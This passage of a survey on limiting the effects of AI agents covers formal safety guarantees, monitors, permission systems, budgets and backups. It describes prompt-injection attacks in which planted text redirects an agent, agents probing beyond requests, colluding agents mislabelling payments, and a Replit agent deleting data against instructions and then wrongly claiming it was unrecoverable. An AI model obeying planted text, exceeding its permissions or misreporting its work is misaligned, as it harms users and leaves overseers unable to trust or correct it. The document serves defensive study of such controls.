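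Unlike an impact measure, this method doesn't require the agent to see the whole state of the world. It still needs a definition of harm and some source of evidence about it, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They also list unsolved practical problems, including how to compute the probabilities for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in an imperfect estimate. The bound is most useful where engineers can list every way a system might behave, such as the possible faults in a known machine.

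### Proof against a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of dangerous AI systems to provide the kind of assurance that society expects for aircraft and nuclear plants. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the model:

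P(system breaks the specification | world model) ≤ agreed limit

Suppose an AI agent controls a chlorine pump at a waterworks, and the specification limits chlorine in the water to 4 milligrams per litre. In the world model, the incoming water contains no chlorine, and the pump at full power adds 3 milligrams to each litre flowing past. No command the agent could send would break the limit, so the verifier needs no information about how the agent works.

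But if the flow of water halves, the same pump adds 6 milligrams per litre. The proof was correct, but the model left out low flow. Engineers can fix the model by measuring the lowest flow the pipe carries, because the plant has few parts and its chemistry is well understood. Sensors show the state of the system, and a single number defines the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues cite controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars as real cases where engineers have written adequate models by hand.

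Suppose the waterworks also lets the agent negotiate with chemical suppliers. The outcome now depends on what people believe, want and remember, which no sensor measures. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write accurate models by hand for systems that deal with users, the economy or fragile ecosystems. One option they suggest is to model a range of human behaviour and prove that the system is safe for all of it. This is rigorous, but a range wide enough to cover everything a supplier might do will often include behaviour that leads to harm, and then the system cannot be proved safe.

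Small errors in the model also compound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 100 steps. Keeping it at 99% would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 or less.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include estimates of its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Both points are fair. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only how one plan will go, while a verifier has to cover every plan the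 system might choose.

### Models of what software agents will do

A computer's file system is easier to model than a supplier. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, describe an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write files and whether it is in a protected folder. From activity logs, they estimate how often each type of action leads from one situation to another. They then calculate the highest probability of irreversible harm that any series of permitted actions could produce, and forbid actions until that probability falls below a chosen limit. The result holds for any AI model restricted to the permitted actions, so a company could switch models without repeating the calculation.

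When the logs contain too few examples of an action, the calculation assumes the worst result that engineers have listed as possible. This assumption protected the filter from a hazard missing from the logs, while a simpler method that relied on the logs classified the system as safe and failed. In a test file system, seven controllers completed 1,050 runs with no unsafe outcome. By the 3/*n* rule, that record alone shows a failure rate below about 0.3% in similar runs.

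The guarantee depends on engineers choosing the right facts and listing every possible result of every action. If a tool can do something that isn't on the list, the guarantee no longer applies. The surveyors could meet these conditions for a storage agent that works in one folder, as long as the facts included whether a backup exists, but not for an agent that browses the web.

For open-ended work, developers have started to use language models as world models, which predict what an action will lead to. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that an agent choosing the action with the best predicted outcome may favour actions about which the model is too optimistic. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made every action by four agents pass a prediction check. All four followed safety rules better in digital office work, but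 three completed fewer simulated household tasks safely. The office tasks required about six times as much text processing with the checks, and predictions further ahead were less reliable. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so the agents may have benefited from having to reconsider their actions, regardless of what was predicted.

### The British attempt to build a gatekeeper

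Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, the best-funded project mentioned in this literature and a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, the planned applications included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

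The plan changed in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme would stop investing in specialized AI systems and expand the mathematical toolkit instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* says this moved £18 million. It also acknowledges that timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through a gatekeeper has become less likely.

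Dalrymple has since handed over the leadership, and the programme is turning its tools into open software. ARIA expects that the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Both are sensible places to start, because engineers design chips and programs to written specifications and can often simulate them exactly. A clinical trial would have required a model of how patients respond to the drug, which isn't known before the trial.

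## Why are unforeseen action sequences so hard to govern?

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that several actions cause together. Suppose an online shop with $10,000 in its account lets an AI agent refund up to $100 to any customer whose parcel is lost. One weekend the courier's tracking system fails and lists every parcel as lost, so the agent refunds $100 to each customer who complains. After 100 refunds the account is empty, and on Monday the shop can't pay its suppliers.

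The agent had permission to issue every refund and a good reason for each. A reviewer forecasting the consequences of each refund would have approved nearly all of them too, because a shop with thousands of dollars can afford to lose $100. A check on the last refund might have raised an alarm, but by then $9,900 was gone. To see the problem in time, someone has to judge the action sequence, the ordered series of actions, as a whole.

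Other sequences cause harm through the combination of steps rather than their total. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the summary to a mailing list. The agent has permission for each step, but together they send confidential salary data outside the company. The paper calls this "permission laundering".

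### Ten trillion sequences

Unforeseen action sequences are hard to govern because nobody can list all the sequences to permit or forbid. An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of 10 steps has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about ten trillion. A computer checking a million sequences a second would need almost four months to check them all, and an eleventh step would raise that to six and a half years. Real agents have far more than 20 options, since an email can contain any text.

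But a single rule can cover many sequences. If reading the salary file and sending an email are two of the 20 actions, the rule "no email after reading the salary file" forbids about 880 billion of the ten trillion sequences. The refunds are even simpler, because 100 of them empty the account in any order, whatever else the agent does in between. Software that keeps a running total has only 101 cases to consider, from zero refunds to 100.

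ChainCaps applies this kind of reasoning to data. It gives every piece of data a list of the places it may go, and when a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only to places that appear on every list:

places for the result = tool's limit ∩ places for input 1 ∩ places for input 2 ∩ …

The agent may show the salary figures on the manager's screen but may not email them. It may send the web figures anywhere. It may therefore show a summary of both on the screen but may not email it without a signed exception, no matter how many more steps it takes.

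Jiang and colleagues tested five AI models on 56 tasks designed to make them leak or misuse data. Depending on the model, the attacks succeeded in 25–68% of runs without the rule and in at most 4.8% with it. The models still completed at least 96% of ordinary tasks, but the software wrongly blocked 20% of a harder set, even when it started afresh for each task. The results depend heavily on who writes the lists. In a separate test, lists by experts blocked every attack, while naive ones blocked 27.3%.

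In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) sort everything an agent has done so far into one of 60 situations, based on the most sensitive data it has seen (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four) and whether its actions can be undone (three). They used recorded runs of a Claude model in a simulated workplace to estimate how likely an agent is to commit a violation within the next few steps. In 72 further runs, their monitor caught 36 of 38 violations and raised false alarms in four of the 34 safe runs. An AI judge that saw only one step at a time caught 20 violations and raised 13 false alarms. The labels were crude because the software couldn't check what an email contained, so an agent that had carefully removed all personal details might still have counted as leaking them.

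Users can also deliberately split a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes a safety component that summarizes the whole exchange before each action and steers the model to stop once a harmful goal becomes apparent.

All these methods depend on someone choosing what to track. ChainCaps tracks where data goes, so it would let all 100 refunds through. The 60 situations in SafetyDrift don't include the amount spent, so the second refund and the hundredth could look identical.

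### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes a control for cases where nobody knows what to track. The proposal is aimed at human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, and the argument has five steps:

1. Designers choose which actions an agent can take, so they can leave out any that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon.
2. A series of harmless actions can still bring the world to a state in which the next one, normally harmless, causes a disaster.
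3. The usual remedy is to check each action against the current state of the world. But nobody can observe that state fully, or knows which parts of it would warn of an unprecedented catastrophe.
4. An agent's own actions are observable, so regulators should judge the sequence of actions, whatever state the world was in at the start.
5. A sequence is acceptable if it is similar enough to sequences with a strong safety record. The simplest measure of similarity is length. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators can allow *T*.

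A developer would submit to the regulator a list of the actions the agent may take, an autonomy limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The autonomy limit is the number of actions the agent may take before a human has to intervene, and the developer must explain how it counts them. This is a form of authorization in which the regulator authorizes an amount of independence.

There is a good argument for limiting the length of action sequences, since even a small risk per action adds up over a long job. A limit also works without a list of harms, which permission rules and impact measures both need to some extent.

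Osogami accepts that the proposal would slow the growth of AI autonomy and describes this as the intention. If regulators needed a month of evidence for each extra action, it would take more than 82 years for an agent to get from 10 actions to 1,000. They could allow larger increases, but each would take the agent further beyond its safety record.

### A clean record up to the 99th refund

The furniture shop shows how the step from *T* − 1 to *T* can fail. Suppose the regulator has seen thousands of runs with up to 99 refunds, and the shop could pay its suppliers after every run. The length rule would allow 100 refunds, even though the hundredth would empty the account.

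Osogami's formal argument assumes that a slightly longer sequence is at most slightly more dangerous. It also assumes that after a sequence with a strong record, no single permitted action causes a catastrophe. But when the shop has $100 left after 99 refunds, one more ordinary refund is enough to ruin it.

By Osogami's definition, a sequence is "strongly acceptable" only if all its close neighbours are acceptable too, so a sequence of 99 refunds never deserved that rating. The regulator, however, has only the record of past runs, and a record without failures doesn't show whether the next action is safe. A sensible regulator would notice the falling balance, but that requires monitoring the state of the world, and the length rule is meant for cases where nobody knows what to monitor.

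Length is also a weak guide to danger. An agent can leak the salary data in three actions (read, summarize and send), while another can harmlessly rename 10,000 photographs. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's simulations, risk depended heavily on the type of task. Once an agent doing research or client correspondence had reached even a mild level of risk, it had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. For programming and system administration, the chance was below 5% from any level. Because the labels were crude, these figures are better evidence that tasks differ than of the true rates.

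Osogami agrees that the length of an action sequence is "not a direct proxy for risk", but argues that a longer sequence lets an agent achieve more, including more harm, so the number of dangerous sequences grows with length even if most long ones are safe. Regulators could also set different length limits for different kinds of agent, perhaps stricter ones for those that control physical equipment. They could count only the actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and ignore an agent's internal reasoning.

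Deciding what counts as one action is another problem, because a developer could count a script that issues 100 refunds as a single action. Osogami would require every action on an agent's list to be safe on its own, and considers an agent unfit for deployment if its list is too open-ended to check. This would prevent developers from hiding unsafe sequences inside single actions, but it would also rule out coding agents that can run any script they write.

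*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* instead measures autonomy by how much an agent must involve its user. An agent that must consult the user before every action has low autonomy, however capable it is. An outside body could issue certificates describing how an agent behaves. Measuring autonomy this way avoids counting steps, but frequent consultation would bring back approval fatigue.

### Ten agents and one account

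Suppose a shop runs ten refund agents and a human reviews each one after ten refunds. Each agent stays within its limit, but together they can empty the account before anyone reviews their work.

Osogami would deal with this by judging all the agents' actions together, as a graph that shows which actions depend on which. The length rule becomes a size rule: a graph of *N* actions is acceptable once graphs of *N* − 1 actions have a strong record. If one controller directs all ten agents, it can count their actions. Otherwise the agents would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami acknowledges having no solution for agents that combine by chance.

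Limits on what each agent can do have a similar weakness. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents can reach a forbidden result together even if neither could reach it alone. For example, one agent might hold an encrypted customer database while the other holds the key. As Spera acknowledges, security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. Ordinary work also often combines abilities, and 42.6% of the recorded multi-tool tasks in the study had a step that needed several at once.

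The same work describes a way to check what a group of agents can do. The check starts with all the agents' abilities, adds whatever those abilities make possible in combination, and repeats until nothing new appears. If reading the customer database isn't on the final list, the group can't do it. A computer can run this check quickly without trying every sequence, but someone must first list every ability and every way abilities combine. If nobody recorded that a key opens the database, the check will pass the two agents as safe.

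A company that controls all its agents might manage such a list. But even then, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". For example, agents that are supposed to check each other can reinforce each other's mistakes. Their guidance covers only agents within one organization, and they leave agents with separate owners to future work.

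The problem is much harder when the agents have different owners. If the courier, the shop, the bank and some of the customers all use agents, each owner sees only its own logs. The courier sees a faulty tracking system and the bank sees 100 valid payments, but nobody has a record of the whole sequence.

### Two impossibility proofs

Some questions about sequences are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case, however long it runs. The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can answer it for every program.

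Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved a similar result about permissions. They describe a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. Each cell contains that user's or program's rights over the file. Commands change the table when certain rights are present. For example, the owner of a file may give someone else the right to read it. A right "leaks" when a command adds it to a cell that didn't have it.

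Before sharing a file with an agent, a manager might want to know whether any series of commands could give a stranger the right to read it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every permission system, because a permission table and its commands can imitate any computer program. Each row of the table represents one cell of the program's memory, and the rights in that row represent what the cell stores. The commands change these rights as the program would change its memory, and a command adds a special right only when the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict whether a right will leak would therefore solve the halting problem.

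Harrison and colleagues explain that the proof doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular system. If each command makes only one change to the table, an algorithm can always find the answer. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof of this result, but their corrected proof reaches the same conclusion. An algorithm can also always find the answer if commands can't create new users or files, though it may take impractically long.

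One of the more useful exceptions is a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, a program can check whether the system is secure in time proportional to the system's size. Users can create new objects and pass rights around indefinitely, so the number of possible sequences is unlimited. The check still works because the rules for passing on rights are few and simple.

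*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that no checker can always tell whether a program will harm people. For any program, one could write a second program that runs the first and then does something harmful. The second program does harm only if the first one finishes, so a checker that could always predict harm would also reveal whether the first one finishes. No method can do that for every program. The argument covers a superintelligent AI on the assumption that it could run any program.

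*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, accepts the mathematics but disputes its importance, because engineers need to check particular programs, not every possible one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Developers could also design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER concedes that the consequences of a complex program may still be very hard to predict in practice.

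Alfonseca and colleagues recognize that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they doubt that an AI system restricted in this way could help with epidemics or climate change. They also accept that a checker with a small error rate may be possible. In a 2016 draft, they observed that people use their phones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war.

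CSER is right about the proof, but many of today's agents write and run their own programs, so its suggested restriction would change how they work. A time limit is milder. An operator who stops every program after an hour only needs to know what each program can do within that hour, which is decidable in principle. Deciding it may still take far too long, as with the ten trillion sequences.

Another option is to block any program that the checker can't prove safe. Harrison and colleagues point to a comparable test for the grammars of programming languages. Any grammar that passes is unambiguous, but some unambiguous grammars fail. Such a safety checker would block some harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one if its model of the world were correct.

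The proof about harm also makes one part of the problem easier than it is in practice. It assumes the program contains a single command known to harm people, so the only question is whether the program will ever reach it. The furniture shop's agent had no such command, so even a checker with unlimited computing power would have needed someone to specify that an empty account was a disaster.

### Foresight in permission lists and forecasts

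A permission list depends on its author foreseeing which permitted actions will combine badly. The shop's manager set the $100 limit with one lost parcel in mind, and didn't think of a weekend when the tracking system would list every parcel as lost. Someone who forecast the outcome of each refund could easily have missed this too, because each forecast would have been accurate for a single refund and nobody would have known to forecast the combined effect of 100.

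A rule about the result needs less foresight, because it doesn't depend on how the harm happens. If the account must never fall below $5,000, the agent has to stop after 50 refunds, whether a courier's mistake, a fraud or a programming error caused them. The manager doesn't have to predict any of these causes, but must know that the account matters and be able to read its balance.

That is easy for money and much harder for a customer's trust or a stranger's safety. If nobody has imagined a catastrophe, overseers have no measure of it to check and no particular action to forbid. Osogami's limit on length would still apply, but it would interrupt long harmless jobs and let short dangerous ones through.

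## Can limits on effects work in deployed agents?

The furniture shop could enforce a $5,000 minimum balance because its bank can refuse a payment. Limits on other effects also need a record of what the agents have done so far and a checkpoint that can block the next action. Researchers have proposed several systems of this kind but have tested them almost entirely in simulations. Companies have far more experience with backups and with machines too weak to cause a disaster.

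### Permission to cause an effect

Wei and Xiong propose that users grant an agent permission to produce a set of effects for one task, instead of access to tools. Each effect specifies a type of action (such as reading, disclosing, changing or spending), what it acts on, who receives the result and, where relevant, an amount. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the third quarter's expenses and send the summary to their manager, Alice. The grant covers reading the receipts and disclosing the summary to Alice, and it expires after 24 hours.

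An ordinary mail server can't enforce this grant, so Wei and Xiong would give each tool an effect contract, a signed list of everything a request to the tool could cause, including effects on third parties. A checkpoint compares the contract with the grant before the request goes through. Suppose one of the receipts contains the planted line "also copy finance-bob", and the agent obeys. The contract for that message lists a disclosure to Bob, which the grant doesn't cover, so the checkpoint blocks the message without having to recognize the line as an attack.

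The argument for safety is short (⊆ means "is contained in"):

actual effects ⊆ effects in the contract ⊆ effects in the grant

Whoever writes the contract must list every effect the tool could have, and the checkpoint checks that the grant covers the whole list. If the list is complete and the check works, the agent can't cause an effect outside the grant, whatever sequence of actions it chooses. A vague contract makes the agent less useful but doesn't make it less safe. If the contract for a mail tool lists only "may send anything to anyone", the checkpoint refuses even the message to Alice.

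Limits on amounts need a shared record. Suppose two agents share a $500 travel budget and each tries to book a $300 flight at the same time. If each agent checks the balance before paying, both see $500 and they spend $600 in total. Wei and Xiong's design checks the balance and reserves the money in one indivisible step, so one agent reserves $300 and the other finds only $200 left. A payment with an unknown result counts as spent until someone establishes what happened. A user could still spend $5,000 by splitting the work into ten tasks with $500 each, so the design also allows a cap on all of a user's tasks together.

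Wei and Xiong prove five guarantees, all of which depend on conditions that the operator has to meet.

| Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| An agent can't pass on more authority than it has | Every checkpoint verifies the signed grant |
| Text that an agent reads can't widen its authority | Grants and contracts arrive through a signed channel, separate from that text |
| No effect occurs outside the grant | Contracts list every possible effect, and every effect passes a checkpoint |
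| Agents that share a budget can't overspend it | The spending record updates in one step, and payments stop if it is unavailable |
| Restrictions survive when data moves between systems | Both systems carry the same labels and rules |

Accurate contracts are the hardest condition to meet. A company can describe its own tools, but for an outside service it has to rely on documentation, tests and observed behaviour, and it may not notice that a contract omits an effect until that effect does damage. Labels are also a problem because neither the Model Context Protocol nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has built-in support for them. Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with their model and found none that covered all of it. They have not measured how their own design performs in deployment or what it would cost to run.

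### Limits taken from past behaviour

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Purdue University and the AI company Perplexity, describes a system that works without effect contracts. Before a task starts, an AI model turns any limits in the user's request into rules, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum of $200 per transfer or three emails. Ordinary software then checks every tool call and blocks any that breaks a rule. It also blocks tools that don't appear in the records of similar tasks.

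Users rarely state every limit, so RATION derives others from past runs. It counts total tool calls, tool calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). It sets the threshold for each count at the level that 95% of past runs stayed within.

When an agent's action would exceed a threshold, RATION holds the action, tells the agent to reread the request and reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. If the agent proposes the action again, the action can go ahead as long as it breaks no other limit. This leniency is reasonable because about one normal run in 20 exceeds any given threshold, so a firm block would stop legitimate work.

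Such a threshold could have flagged the furniture shop's bad weekend even though nobody had anticipated the courier's tracking fault. If 95% of past runs had involved five refunds or fewer, RATION would have flagged the sixth for the agent to reconsider. But because the threshold rises each time, it would have flagged only eight of the 100 refunds, and each time the agent could have concluded that the shop owed the customer money. When a user is available, Du and colleagues would let the user decide instead. A shop manager who saw that refunds were far above normal would probably investigate.

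The researchers tested RATION on four benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads.

| Benchmark | Attack success without RATION | Attack success with RATION | Tasks completed under attack without RATION | Tasks completed under attack with RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DTap** | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| **AgentDyn** | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
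| **AgentDojo** | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| **ASB** | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

DTap is the hardest of the four. A rival defence that restricts which tools an agent can use reduced attack success on DTap to 11.2%, but agents completed only 27.3% of their tasks under attack. RATION's advantage is that it stops many attacks while still letting the agent do its job.

Most of the improvement came from the limits in users' requests, which reduced attack success on AgentDyn from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of usual tools reduced it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds reduced it to 1.4%. In DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds did not change attack success. Some of the most effective rules, such as a permitted recipient, are close to ordinary permissions.

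The thresholds may be more useful when an agent oversteps the user's request on its own. In 12 tasks where a requested web page was missing, unprotected agents behaved unsafely in ten, mostly by probing parts of the web that the user hadn't asked them to search. Agents using RATION didn't behave unsafely in any of the 12. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the cumulative thresholds, though 12 tasks are too few to establish a reliable rate.

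Counts of calls and tokens are only stand-ins for consequences. Like Osogami's limit on length, they can miss a short sequence that does serious harm. A company could count dollars or customer records instead, but it would have to decide which quantities matter. The tests also favoured RATION because the thresholds came from other tasks in the same benchmarks, and a company's new work may resemble its old work less closely than those tasks resemble each other. The main tests used GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, which are well behind today's best models.

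### A budget for irreversible losses

Counting actions treats a draft order and a signed contract alike, although the draft is much easier to cancel. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by what it takes to reverse them. Some change nothing, and others, such as moving a file, can be undone exactly. Cancelling a hotel booking may require a fee, and publishing a secret can't be reversed. Once an agent has acted, a more capable model can't make the action easier to reverse.

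Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, proposes a running total of the losses that would remain after a company had recovered whatever it could. All its agents draw on the same budget, and software outside the agents allows an action only if:

losses already committed + losses reserved + likely loss from this action ≤ budget

In the main simulation, a company has 50 purchasing agents that can each place orders of up to $50,000, and it can tolerate $250,000 of losses in a day. A supplier's price alert then gives every agent a reason to buy at once. The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but each order counts against the $250,000 budget at 52% of its value, which is enough to cover the loss on 95% of orders. A $20,000 order therefore uses $10,400, and the budget has room for 24 of them. With average recovery, those 24 orders lose $120,000, about half of what the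 company can tolerate.

Without the shared budget, every order passed its own check, yet losses exceeded the limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. With the budget, losses stayed within the limit in every run. When Mohammadi increased the number of agents to 1,000, losses reached 48 times the limit without the budget but still stayed within it when the budget was used. An automatic shut-off that reacted to actual losses worked less well because it acted only after the orders had gone out. When its information arrived late, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

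The budget allowed only 14% of the orders in the rush, and once it ran out, even routine orders had to wait. A company might accept this to avoid ruin, but a hospital ordering medicines might not. Mohammadi would let a person approve a limited number of exceptions and record them separately.

Estimating the loss from each action is harder. Suppose the event that caused the rush also makes orders harder to cancel, so the company recovers only 25% of their value. The company now loses $360,000 on the same 24 orders, although the recorded total is still less than $250,000. When Mohammadi simulated this kind of fall in recovery, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Raising the charge during the rush helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately. When colluding agents labelled final payments as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

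Shared causes are probably common, because agents often respond to the same information. In public benchmark records that Mohammadi analysed, a single planted instruction led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to cause the same external effect. An irreversibility budget still requires someone to estimate how large a loss each action could cause and whether many actions could go wrong together, although no one has to predict the sequence of actions. Some losses also have no common unit, so a company would need separate budgets for money, exposed data and reputational damage, and it would struggle to put a number on the last of these.

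Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, trace the idea of rationing risk to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON suggested that intelligence staff spend risk tokens to see sensitive documents. Parkinson and colleagues would charge an agent for every minute it holds extra authority, and charge more for more powerful access.

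They would also forbid some combinations outright. An agent that had read both private data and untrusted web pages could not get permission to send messages outside the company, even if it gave up access to the data, because it might still have the data in its memory. This restriction directly limits disclosures, but nobody has yet tested how well the whole scheme works. Operators also shouldn't rely on agents to track their own budgets, since *BAGEN* (2026) finds that agents' estimates of how much budget they will use are unstable and systematically too optimistic.

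### Staging, backups and undo

An operator can also make an agent prepare a change without carrying it out. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* give the example of an agent that publishes a make-up quiz. A teacher approves the exact questions, the student who will receive them and the opening time. The approval lasts 15 minutes and works only once. Just before publishing, the software checks that none of the approved details has changed, and afterwards it records what happened.

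The lecture recommends human approval only for actions with outside consequences, such as sending emails or publishing grades, and two approvers or a special emergency procedure for destructive actions. Reading files and running tests need no approval. Fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue, and the approver sees the action's effect instead of a technical command. Approval becomes impractical when an agent's main job is to send thousands of emails.

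Backups limit the damage when nobody stops a deletion. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. According to UT Austin, the agent then told the user that the data could not be recovered, but restoring it worked.

A backup works whether data was lost through a mistake, an attack or an agent's refusal to follow instructions. It has to be stored where the agent's login can't reach it, and someone should test that it can restore the data. Even if a backup saves the data, as at PocketOS, the disruption can last for hours.

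Approvals can go out of date too. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes reducing an agent's authority when the evidence for its safety no longer applies. For example, if a company has tested a trading agent only in calm markets and prices start to swing violently, the system could lower the agent's trading limit, require human approval or allow it only to make recommendations.

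The system gives each change in authority a new version number. If the agent gets approval for a trade under version 41 and its limit falls before the trade goes out, the checkpoint moves to version 42 and rejects the trade. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker. The system also depends on someone knowing which conditions the original safety tests relied on. If a condition isn't listed, it could change without reducing the agent's authority.

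### Rules written by ordinary users

Most people won't write effect contracts or estimate the likely loss from an order. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested a simpler option in August 2026. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised the scripted 18-action day, in which seven actions went beyond the user's requests. Some participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

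| How permission worked | Prompts per participant | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Participants decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allowed some actions and participants decided on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participants set four rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them as prompts. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% among participants who decided on every action. The study can't show why. The difference in blocking between the rules and the AI reviewer was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

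Private information was the clearest missed opportunity. None of the user's requests required access to it, so "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions without interfering with any request. Only 10 of the 35 participants with rules chose "never". Participants couldn't know what the day would involve, and "ask" must have looked like a safe compromise.

These results are stronger evidence against broad categories than against limits on effects in general. Participants couldn't set a spending cap, name a permitted recipient or limit the number of deletions. The study also measured breaches of permission, some of which did little harm, such as an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Every participant with rules who got a prompt about that call approved it. Because the day was simulated, nobody risked their own money or data.

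Even decisive rules need software that can identify each tool's consequences. In a separate test, an AI model classified tools from their descriptions. It missed 14% of the tools a "never" rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. It also couldn't judge individual requests, so it couldn't distinguish a $5 purchase from a $5,000 one.

### Removing the means of a disaster

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed consequence-driven engineering to protect power grids, pipelines and other essential services from cyberattacks. According to Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, its researchers had concluded that nobody could fix every software weakness. They wanted a physical backstop that would limit the damage even after an attacker got in. The method has four steps:

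1. Choose the events that must not happen, such as a power failure that costs more than $1 million to repair.
2. Map the equipment, software and suppliers that could contribute to each event.
3. Work out how an attacker would cause it.
4. Remove the means through engineering or a change in procedure. Where that is impossible, watch for signs of the attack and use other protections.

*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells teams to assume the attacker already has every password, understands the equipment and has plenty of resources. The teams rank events mainly by impact, so they don't need to estimate how likely an attack is. This resembles planning for the worst credible accident at a chemical plant.

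The same assumption suits AI agents, because a physical limit works whether the agent has made a mistake, obeyed an attacker or pursued a goal of its own. The waterworks' pump could raise chlorine to 6 milligrams per litre when the flow halved. A pump with two-thirds of that capacity could not exceed the limit of 4 milligrams per litre at that reduced flow, whatever command the agent sent. A smaller pump wouldn't stop the agent from switching the chlorine off, so the waterworks would need another safeguard against untreated water.

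Software can have similar backstops. A $500 prepaid card limits what an agent can spend, and an agent on a computer with no network connection can't email a customer list. These measures remove useful abilities along with dangerous ones, but they don't depend on an AI model's judgement.

Consequence-driven engineering has been used in practice much more than the other designs. Its first trial, with the utility Florida Power and Light, changed how the company ran its digital systems. A natural gas company used it to identify, across thousands of miles of pipeline, a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better protection. By July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory researchers had conducted more than 35 training and security projects with utilities and defence installations. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* recommends similar methods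 for state energy planning. However, the laboratory itself published Oberhaus's account, which gives no figures on how much damage the method has prevented. None of the projects the account describes involved AI agents.

Limits on effects work best where a disaster can happen only through a few pieces of equipment. Engineers can install a smaller pump, for example, but a fraud that uses millions of ordinary email accounts has no comparable part they could restrict.

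### Beliefs, secrets and other people's systems

An operator can limit money, deletions and disclosures when they pass through tools it controls, because software can count them or check the recipient. Limiting what an agent persuades people to believe is much harder. RATION, for example, checks an agent's tool calls but not its answers. In one attack on it, a customer asked how much was due on an internet bill. The agent looked up the correct amount, $75.89, but followed an instruction planted in the tool's description and told the customer $80.00. Protecting the tool descriptions stopped most attacks of this kind, but an agent could also give a false answer without an attacker. A limit on the number of messages would reduce how many people the agent could mislead, but the messages it did send could still be false.

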